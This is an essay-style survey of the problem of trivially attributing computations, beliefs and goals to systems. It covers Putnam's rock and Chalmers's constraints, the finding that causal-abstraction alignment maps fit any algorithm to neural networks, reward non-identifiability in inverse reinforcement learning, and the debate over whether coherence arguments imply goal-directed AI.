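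Block's machine suggests that a believer must work out its responses rather than retrieve them. Peacocke's case suggests that whatever works them out must also belong to the believer. "Belong" is hard to define here. Distance alone cannot matter, since a robot whose program runs in another building might be one system in two places. If a human operator were steering the body, we would attribute the beliefs to the operator. Dennett could say that the believer is the body and the computer together, but he would still face Block's problem, because the combined system retrieves every response from a table.

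These conditions make the attribution of beliefs depend more on inner mechanism than Dennett wanted. Stich describes Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally uses a quite different program to produce the same actions. Dennett held that we can attribute Mary's beliefs to both with equal success. Stich explains that this protected our view of ourselves as responsible agents. If a belief had to be a particular kind of program, psychologists might discover that people have different programs and conclude that some of them believe nothing. Excluding only ready-made answers is a much weaker requirement, and it allows Ruth, Sally and Martians with unfamiliar psychologies to have beliefs. But someone who opened a head and found such answers on a tape would still have to withdraw every belief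 she had attributed to its owner.

In a mind, unlike in the tape, changing one belief can also change many behaviors. If Aunt Bertha learns that her nephew has been kind to her, that belief affects what she says about him, whether she invites him to dinner and what she puts in her will. The tape has no single state that an engineer could alter to produce all these effects. He would have to find every recorded conversation in which the nephew might matter and rewrite each one separately.

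## Matching internal states to a description, in rocks and in neural networks

We could try to exclude Block's tape machine by requiring a system's inner states, and not just its behaviour, to match a psychological description. The description lists some states and how they arise from perception, lead to one another and produce action. On this approach, a system has those states if its physical states can be paired with them so that both follow the same pattern. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects in this way. Many of them think the pattern is a computation, which would explain how a brain and a silicon chip could share a belief.

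Everything then depends on which pairings count. If any pairing will do, a rock matches almost any description.

### A rock in seven states

Hilary Putnam argued for this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He used finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. One such machine alternates between two states, A and B. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA.

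*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains how Putnam matched a rock to a machine that goes through the states ABABABA. The rock's complete physical state is never the same twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. An interpreter can therefore sort the rock's physical states from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven groups, s1 to s7, one for each minute, with no state in more than one group. The interpreter then defines state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Under these definitions, the rock goes through abababa, which matches the machine's sequence.

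| Minute beginning | Rock | Two-state machine | Thirsty animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | Thirsty |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Searching |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | Drinking |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | Thirsty |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Searching |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | Drinking |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | Thirsty |

The last column matches the rock's states, by the same method, to those of an animal that gets thirsty, looks for water and drinks. A criterion that allows such pairings is trivial in scope, because anything that never repeats a state meets it, and trivial in content, because any such thing meets it under any description. Putnam concluded that having a mind cannot consist in carrying out the right computation, because rocks would then have minds.

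According to Chalmers, the interpreter has labelled the rock's physical states, not the times, which only help to pick out those states. If the rock somehow returned to one of its 12:02 states next week, it would be in state a again.

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* gives a less detailed but better-known version of the argument. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. On his argument, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Shagrir mentions a still earlier version from the 1970s, attributed to Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water standing in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being if we group its states suitably.

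### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had found the underlying problem in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. On his view, we know that things are related in a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

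Suppose someone tells us that four things have the structure of a family in which the first is a parent of the second and third, and the second is a parent of the fourth. We can number any four teacups and define a relation that holds only between cups 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. The teacups then have the structure of the family. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, we can do this with any four objects, so we have learned only that there are four things. In general, as Russell conceded, a purely structural claim is true of every collection with enough members.

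Putnam's rock has enough different states for his interpreter to group them into the required pattern. To say something substantial about the rock, we have to restrict the groupings. David Lewis's preference for natural properties is one such restriction, and it would probably exclude a group like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7". But Chalmers thinks that whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could serve as the restriction. He proposes to restrict the pairings by causation.

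### What the rock would have done

On Chalmers's account, a physical system implements an automaton only if the pairing of states meets this condition:

For every rule P → Q of the automaton, if the system were in any physical state paired with P, that state would cause it to enter a state paired with Q.

The rule has to hold however the system reached the first state. The rock fails this requirement because a lorry passing at 12:03 might have shaken it into a physical state that belongs to none of the seven groups. The rock also fails for any automaton with rules that the run does not use. If the automaton would go from a further state C to a further state D, some state of the rock must correspond to C and reliably lead to one that corresponds to D. Putnam matched the rock only to the record of one run, called a trace in computer science, and many different automata can produce the same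 trace.

This counterfactual constraint is easy to satisfy. Chalmers shows that an object needs only a clock, which is a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever it is set. With the dial at 1, the interpreter pairs successive clock readings with the states the automaton goes through. If state C never comes up, the interpreter pairs it with the first clock reading at dial setting 2, and pairs later readings at that setting with the states that follow C. The interpreter repeats this with new dial settings until every state is paired. All the counterfactuals hold because the clock would have run the same way at any dial setting. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch on the surface as the dial, so many rocks may satisfy the constraint.

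He blames the use of automata without inputs, which can only follow a fixed sequence, like a wind-up toy. A thinking being would have acted differently if events around it had gone differently. Adding inputs and outputs excludes rocks, which don't respond correctly to any input. But Putnam claimed that any system with the right input-output behavior would still implement every automaton with that behavior, whatever happened inside it.

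Chalmers has an example that makes this claim look absurd. One machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. Only the second seems to test for primes. The counterfactual constraint appears to distinguish them, since a different number would not change the simple machine's internal states in the way it would change the prime-tester's. But suppose the simple machine also has a dial and keeps a list of all the numbers it has received. Its physical state is then different for every series of inputs. The interpreter can read the list, work out what state the prime-tester would be in after those inputs, and match that state to the simple machine's physical state. All the counterfactuals hold again, although the interpreter has done all the arithmetic.

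Chalmers found the result counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. It would mean that two people who behave alike in all circumstances have the same mental states, as long as each carries a video camera and a dial. Block's tape machine might also pass, because its place on the tape depends on everything typed so far.

Bishop (2002) argues against the counterfactual constraint in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. If a mental state depends only on what actually happens during the run, a rock can have it. Tim Maudlin makes a related argument about consciousness. Blocking an idle connection in a machine makes some counterfactuals false, but it is hard to believe that this would change the machine's experience. Whatever its merits for experience,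 this argument has much less force for beliefs and goals, since wanting a door shut, for example, is largely a matter of what one would do if it blew open.

### Independently variable parts

The list of inputs defeats the constraint because each state of the automaton is a single label, which an interpreter can attach to anything. Chalmers therefore turned to what he called combinatorial state automata, whose states have parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part changes according to a rule that may depend on the other parts. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' possible values. A hundred parts with two values each have about 10³⁰ combinations, and there is no reason to think that a hundred regions of a rock would obey the rules in all of them.

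Keeping records no longer helps much. A region's next value can depend on the other regions, so each region would have to record the previous states of all of them. In an automaton with three parts, every record would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. The system would soon be larger than the known universe. Such a system is still conceivable, but Chalmers thinks it should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but leaves the details open.

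The requirement for separate regions is essential because, if an interpreter could define the parts by grouping states of the whole system, any system that implemented the corresponding automaton without parts would also implement the one with parts. But Chalmers recognised that the requirement is also too strict. An ordinary computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place and keeps track of where it is, so no fixed region holds it.

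There is still some freedom in how to interpret a system, since every system implements a one-state automaton and a real computer implements many complicated ones at once. This seems harmless to Chalmers, because the system still has to fit each description. Shagrir sees a problem for the view that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, because a single system might then have several minds at once.

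A single gate with three voltage levels can carry out two computations. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes "and" if we count only high as 1, and "or" if we count both high and medium as 1. When one input is high and the other medium, the output is medium, which means 0 in the first scheme and 1 in the second. Both schemes are simple and support every counterfactual, so the constraints give no reason to prefer either.

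Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out his wall running WordStar. He thought this would not help, because something is a 0 or a 1 only relative to somebody who treats it as one. He contrasted this with a carburettor, which we define by its physical effects, so nobody says one could be made out of pigeons. He is right that the labels depend on an observer, as the gate shows. But a definition that requires a pattern of causes among separate parts also concerns physical effects, and whether an object has that pattern does not depend on the observer.

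*Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) goes further and accepts Searle's premise. It argues that even if everything computes everything, a claim about what a system computes can be as substantial as anyone could reasonably want, relative to a particular way of regarding the system. For example, once we have chosen which voltages count as 1, it is a fact that a given logic gate computes "and". For goals and beliefs, however, we would still need a reason for choosing one way of regarding the system over another.

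According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, philosophers who defend the computational theory of mind generally accept that unrestricted pairing of physical states with computational states would undermine it, and they respond by adding constraints. Each constraint weakens the functionalist claim that a mind could be made of almost anything because only the pattern matters. The more the constraints require of the underlying physical regions and mechanisms, the more a psychological description depends on what the system is made of.

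### Testing for an algorithm in a neural network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a great advantage over anyone who studies rocks or brains, because they can read and change every number in the network. Many use causal abstraction to test whether a network follows a given algorithm. They change something inside the network and check whether its output changes as the algorithm requires.

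Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the method with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within one pair, same or different, is also the relation within the other. Two diamonds and two smiling faces should get a "yes", and so should a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons have not succeeded. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

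- B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

Suppose a network receives two diamonds and two different faces, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0, and the answer is "no". In a second run, the first pair is a diamond and a square, so B₁ is 0. If part of the network stores B₁, copying that part's state from the second run into the first should make both variables 0, and the network should answer "yes" even though its input still contains two diamonds. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which it gives the algorithm's answer.

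The difficult step is finding the part that stores B₁, because trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Imagine a layer of two neurons with activations x and y, where x + y carries B₁ and x − y carries B₂. Replacing x alone would disturb both variables. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each variable has an axis of its own, and we can replace one without touching the other. In general, researchers use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to redescribe all the activations h in a layer. They exchange the chosen coordinates and then translate back:

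new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the coordinates for B₁ taken from the other run)

In earlier work on the same-or-different task, Geiger and other researchers found no set of neurons that stored the variables separately, but they found the variables after applying a rotation. They find such a map by training φ until the exchanges produce the answers that the algorithm requires.

### Why any algorithm fits

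The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any reversible function of a layer, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

- One could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as one can with pieces of text.
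- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

They regard these as reasonable for real networks. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds before training for transformers, the usual design for language models.

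The same-or-different task shows how the proof works. No two inputs produce the same activations, so the activations determine which objects were in the input. The map φ can therefore compute whether the first two objects are the same, store the result in one coordinate as B₁, and record the input in another. An exchange can then produce a combination that no input could, such as B₁ = 0 (different) alongside a record of two diamonds. Because this combination never occurs naturally, the prover can choose which activations φ⁻¹ maps it to, and picks ones that lead to the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and the first guarantees that there is enough room for all the combinations. Without an exchange, the network's own answer is already correct.

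So the network need not have compared the two diamonds. The map makes the comparison when it translates the network's states into variables, and selects the answer when it translates them back. Chalmers's machine with a list of inputs passed as a prime-tester in the same way, because it had the right outputs and a complete record of its inputs, and the interpreter supplied the remaining computation. Chalmers ruled this out by requiring a separate physical region for each variable, but an unrestricted alignment map can define a variable by any grouping of a whole layer's states. Restoring his requirement would also exclude the genuine cases, because trained networks spread their variables over shared neurons.

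The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so it doesn't imply that a chess program is forecasting the weather. But a psychologist who wants to know how a system solves a problem is choosing among algorithms with the same outputs, and the unrestricted test cannot help with that choice.

### Scores for untrained networks

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used three kinds of alignment map. One left the neurons as they were, another was linear, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network with up to ten layers. They first applied these to a small three-layer network that did the same-or-different task almost perfectly. With linear maps, B₁ and B₂ were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two, as earlier researchers had found. With the non-linear map, the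 scores were close to perfect in every layer.

They then tried untrained networks, whose connections still had their random starting values. Even so, the most complex maps achieved more than 80 per cent on the small untrained network.

The other experiment used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at many stages of training. The models are given a short story, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, and have to continue it with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver and recipient are named in the same order as when the two people were first mentioned, or in reverse.

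| Network | Alignment map | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | Linear | High in early layers, much lower in the third |
| Small network, trained | Non-linear | Near-perfect in all layers |
| Small network, untrained | Most complex non-linear | Over 80% |
| Pythia, untrained, all sizes | Non-linear | 100% |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, fully trained | Linear | Near-perfect |

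The Pythia model with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues could also match the two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The fit for these two models was worse after training than before. The theorem assumes that the network gives correct answers, so it does not cover these results. The matches are possible because the map can supply answers that the network itself does not produce.

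An engineer cannot use such a score to tell whether a language model has learned the algorithm, because untrained models get the same score.

The experiments also show limits to the triviality. A third algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the first object and compares everything at the end. No kind of map scored much above 50 per cent for it, which is what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since the network does seem to store the first object. More importantly, a map trained for the mango task on stories with some names did badly on stories with other names. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model keeps track of who gave what to whom.

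### What linear maps assume

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the proof, because a linear map cannot compute whether two things are the same. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b is above a cut-off t when they are equal and below t when they differ. The two equal cases give 0 > t and w₁ + w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The two unequal cases give w₁ < t and w₂ < t, so w₁ + w₂ < 2t, which is a contradiction. If rotating a layer reveals a coordinate for "same", the network must have made the comparison before the rotation was applied.

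This safeguard isn't perfect, because an untrained network also has non-linear steps, and its random mixing can make some comparisons readable by chance. Researchers have sometimes found above-chance scores in random networks even with the usual methods. Sutter and colleagues also report that their linear maps occasionally scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

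The restriction also depends on an empirical assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store variables along directions in the space of activations, or in flat subspaces of it. Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment and the recall of facts. But small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store the identity of a symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so no rotation separates the positions. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and numbers as points on a helix.

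Sutter and colleagues count these cases as strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has turned out to need a non-linear map. The circle formed by the days of the week is curved, but it lies in a plane that a rotation, which is a linear map, can separate from the other dimensions. The days therefore need two coordinates, but not necessarily a non-linear map.

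Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of map as a dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network really uses, but if they allow any map, they will find variables everywhere, and nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still keep a minimal definition, on which a network implements an algorithm if some reversible map reveals it. Such a map lets an experimenter control the network by setting B₁ and B₂ to any values. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does.

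They illustrate this with a circuit that has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first two objects are the same, and D₂ records the final answer. The circuit never checks separately whether the last two objects are the same, which is what B₂ records in the original algorithm. But B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂, so we can compute it from D₁ and D₂ and redescribe the circuit as following that algorithm. An experimenter can change B₁ without changing B₂ only by setting D₁ and replacing the rule that produces D₂, but few people would say that the circuit judges whether the last two objects match.

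Geiger and colleagues prefer some descriptions to others because we almost never want to explain only the behaviour we have seen. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we conclude that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, she had only something that worked for faces, not a general idea of sameness. An explanatory map should likewise keep working on inputs that nobody used to find it, and Geiger and colleagues expect this only if it uses variables native to the way the network works. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira.

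This requirement also lets us say that a network has made a mistake. A state that represents something should be able to misrepresent it. If a network wrongly treats one pair of faces as the same, an interpreter with no preference for simple or general algorithms can always choose one that includes this exception. The network would then follow its algorithm perfectly and never be wrong. To say that it mistook one face for another, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well.

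After this reply, the difficulty is to say what "explains" means rather than what "implements" means. People who attribute beliefs and goals want the explanatory kind of match, so they cannot rely on the minimal definition. Geiger and colleagues also hold that good explanations depend on the interests of the people who use them. A machine's goals may therefore depend on who is asking, but only to a limited extent, because an engineer's interests determine which new cases she cares about, not whether the map works in them.

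### Control tasks

Researchers had already faced a simpler form of this problem with probes. A probe is a small program trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy might mean that the network represents the part of speech, or only that the activations identify the word and the probe has memorised that "mango" is a noun.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Suppose one probe gets 95 per cent for parts of speech and 90 per cent for the random labels, while a simpler one gets 94 and 60. The simpler probe is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between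 a probe's two scores its selectivity.

Control tasks did not settle how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recount that other researchers plotted accuracy against complexity, measured how many bits it took to describe the labels using the probe, or trained probes without labels, but the debate ended without agreement. Some researchers have since applied control tasks to causal abstraction. An untrained network is another useful control, because if an alignment map scores 100 per cent on it, the solution plainly comes from the map. Controls of this kind show how much of a score to discount, though they do not prove that a variable is really there.

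### Choosing among the constraints

| Constraint | What it excludes | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The match must hold for what would have happened | Putnam's rock, matched to one run | An object with a clock and a dial; a machine that lists its inputs |
| Each variable must have its own physical region | Machines that pass by keeping a record | Vast imaginary systems |
| The map must be simple | Maps that do the computing themselves | Simple rival groupings, as in the three-level gate |
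| The states must be natural | "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" | Rival groupings that are equally natural |
| The map must work on new cases | Maps that memorise names | Maps that fail only in cases nobody has tried |

The requirement of separate regions is the only one that also excludes many genuine cases, since both virtual memory and trained networks violate it. Limiting the complexity of the map rules out most of the same trivial cases without excluding these genuine ones. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that the wall and the rock fail for reasons of computational complexity. In the prime-tester example, the interpreter could assign the labels only by testing the numbers for primality, so the map was as complicated as the computation it was supposed to find. But some translation is always necessary, so a limit on complexity needs a threshold,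 and Sutter and colleagues' results provide no natural one between a rotation and a ten-layer network.

Naturalness is hard to apply to a neural network because it is unclear whether the natural unit is a neuron, a direction or a plane. Success on new cases gives indirect evidence about this. If exchanging a certain direction has the right effect on names, stories and languages that were not used to find it, the network probably uses that direction. This test is also more practical than the others because anyone can run it and the map can fail it.

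To apply the test to goals, researchers might look for a state in a delivery robot that seems to store its destination. They could then copy that state from a run in which the robot was going to room 12 into one in which it was going to room 30. If the robot now heads for room 12 from any starting point and finds a way round closed doors, even in a building they didn't use when looking for the state, they have good evidence of a single state that directs all this behaviour, which Block's machine lacks.

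They would still have to decide whether the state is a goal or a belief. The robot may want to reach room 12, or it may want to reach Mrs Gardner and believe that she is in room 12. Copying the state would have the same effect on the robot's route in either case, so the state's causes are more informative than its effects. If the state changes when the robot sees Mrs Gardner in another room, it works like a belief about where she is. If it changes only when somebody gives the robot a new order, it works more like a goal.

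## Why any behaviour can be fitted with a goal

Copying a state from one run of a delivery robot into another requires access to the robot's internals. Biologists who study animals usually have to infer goals from behaviour alone, and so does anyone who uses an AI system through a website. Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. The problem of trivial attribution takes its most exact form here, because a short proof shows that every pattern of behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal.

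### A perfect score for everything

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every situation it could face. This includes situations that never arise, so a counterfactual constraint on behaviour adds no information beyond the policy. A reward function scores single steps, usually according to the state of the surroundings and the action. A utility function scores outcomes, which may be complete histories of what the system observed and did. A system maximises a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected score.

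Take any system that follows a definite policy, and call the policy π.

1. Let U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.
2. The system follows π, so it always scores 1, and no policy can score more. It therefore maximises U.

Suppose a rock could either stay or roll away, and its policy is to stay. The utility function U gives 1 to every history in which the rock stays, so the rock is a perfect maximiser of U. If we instead assume that the rock can only stay, there is no other policy to compare with its own, so it maximises every utility function.

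A goal can also be fitted to a system that acts partly at random. Researchers often assume that an agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If a robot turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time and right otherwise, we can set the reward for each turn to the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The rule then gives exactly 80 per cent for left and 20 per cent for right. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula, which also covers agents that look ahead. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, any policy that gives every action some chance has such a reward, but this need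 not be the reward the agent actually has.

### The zero reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that assigns 0 to everything, because all policies are then equally good, as all options are for a rock that is indifferent between them. A researcher who looks only for a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal may get the hypothesis that the system doesn't care about anything.

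Requiring the observed policy π to be strictly better than every alternative would exclude the zero reward, but a short argument in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows that goals could still be attributed trivially. If we take any reward for which π is optimal and add a small bonus ε for every step that follows π, any other policy misses some of the bonus and gains nothing in return, so π is the only best policy. Applied to the zero reward, this gives ε for each step that follows π and 0 for every other step, which is much the same goal as before.

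Ng and Russell looked for rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also added an adjustable penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. Both preferences about what goals should look like are sensible, but the researchers had them before seeing any behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

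People often fail to get what they want, so a method that assumes they act optimally will misidentify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's observed policy.

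"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. It also describes three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function that anyone can build from a policy without understanding the policy. A thermostat that turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm has two states and two actions, which is enough to illustrate all three pairs.

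| | Rational | Anti-rational | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for "on" when cold | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for "off" when cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for "on" when warm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for "off" when warm | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| How the planner chooses | Highest immediate reward | Lowest immediate reward | On when cold, off when warm, whatever the reward |
| Resulting policy | On when cold, off when warm | On when cold, off when warm | On when cold, off when warm |

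The rational thermostat always does what it most prefers. The anti-rational thermostat's planner always picks the option it likes least, so it switches the boiler on whenever the room is cold, even though it hates doing so. The indifferent thermostat has no preferences, and its whole policy is built into its planner. All three match the same table, which covers everything a two-state thermostat could do, so no experiment on its behaviour can tell them apart.

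We can also show by counting how little the behaviour reveals. Suppose the thermostat wants the room warm, wants it cold, or wants nothing. There are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one to each of the three wants, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each want, 16 of the 64 planners produce the policy we observe. If all planners are initially equally likely, the observed behaviour has a probability of one quarter under each want. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so watching the thermostat does not change our estimate of what it wants.

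An assistant trying to help such an agent could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Regret here is how far the assistant's results fall short of the best possible results.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended pair

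Of course, nobody thinks all 64 planners are equally likely. Scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one, and we might hope that the anti-rational thermostat would lose on those grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

1. From any pair that fits the behaviour, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward.
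2. From the policy, a few more instructions build each of the degenerate pairs.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than any pair that fits, including the simplest, where c is the length of the extra instructions.

If the simplest pair for some person takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

A short goal model described the delivery robot's 10,000 turns far better than the full list did, but its shortness does not show that the robot wants anything. The shortest program for the robot's policy may well contain an address and a search for the shortest route. We get the indifferent pair by calling this whole program the planner and adding a reward of zero. A preference for short descriptions favours a program with this structure, but it does not determine which part of the program to call the goal.

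The result is limited because the number c depends on the programming language. A contrived language could give the intended pair the one-character code "0" and make the codes for all other pairs enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one in which c is small, but concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the intended pair is more complex. That second claim is a conjecture, supported by several observations about people. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it affects her less with wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple recipe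 for separating what people want from the mistakes they make. The conjecture is plausible for human beings. For a thermostat, however, "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as short as any other description of what it does, so simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer a degenerate pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both planner and reward changes the complexity by at most c, and conclude that simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. This conclusion seems too strong. A standard simplicity rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so if the double reversal adds ten bits, the reversed pair starts out 1,024 times less likely. But the original pair's advantage comes entirely from the choice of language, and no evidence could correct it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to physics.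 If two physical theories make the same predictions, their relative probability never changes, but this does no harm because physicists can use either. With preferences, someone who wants to help the agent has to know which of the two is right.

Other measures of simplicity don't work much better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered adding the program's running time to its length, but the indifferent pair is still simple by this measure because its planner never uses the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, since each degenerate pair puts all its complexity into one of them. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an interpreter could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest.

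### The dispute over coherence

Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced systems will have goals because they will be too capable to make certain mistakes. Suppose a system will pay £1 to swap painting A for B, £1 to swap B for C, and £1 to swap C for A. After three swaps it has the painting it started with and is £3 poorer. It has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. According to coherence arguments, a system that avoids all such strategies must act as if it maximises expected utility. These writers argue that a very capable system would notice and avoid dominated strategies, so we should expect it to pursue some goal single-mindedly.

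Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied with the two-line construction. A robot that constantly twitches maximises the utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes. An agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a long list of random instructions, also maximises a utility function built to fit its behaviour. None of these agents seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit them. Shah added that such an agent could even be intelligent, since it might predict the future very accurately but never use its predictions to choose what to do.

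The best-known coherence result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, does have content when somebody has fixed what counts as an outcome. Offered £1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of £1 million or a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, many of the same people take the chance of £5 million. If u gives the utility of each sum in millions, their choices require

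0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) and 0.11 u(1) < 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

which is impossible. So no utility function over sums of money fits these people. But if we count "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different outcome from "nothing", we can give it a very low utility and the contradiction disappears. With complete histories as outcomes, an interpreter can always make such a distinction. Even the trader in paintings may simply have wanted to make three swaps.

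Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Inventing preferences to fit the behaviour does not show that the agent is coherent. If the trader really wants only the best painting, it is making a mistake, and an agent that notices such mistakes has a reason to correct them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, but suggests that a system that starts out somewhat goal-directed may come under pressure to become more so. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument technically sound, but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

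These answers and Shah's argument are largely compatible. The pressure Grace describes applies to systems that already care about something, and Shah denied only that intelligence by itself shows that a system does. He agreed that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot, and that a system which maximises an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. Training may give us reason to think that a system cares about something. If developers reward a system for winning games or repairing software, they select against running in circles, even though some utility function would justify it. But this is evidence about how people make AI systems, and it does not follow from a coherence theorem. Grace's answer also presupposes what a criterion for attributing goals should provide, because we need to know what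 an agent actually prefers before we can tell whether it is coherent.

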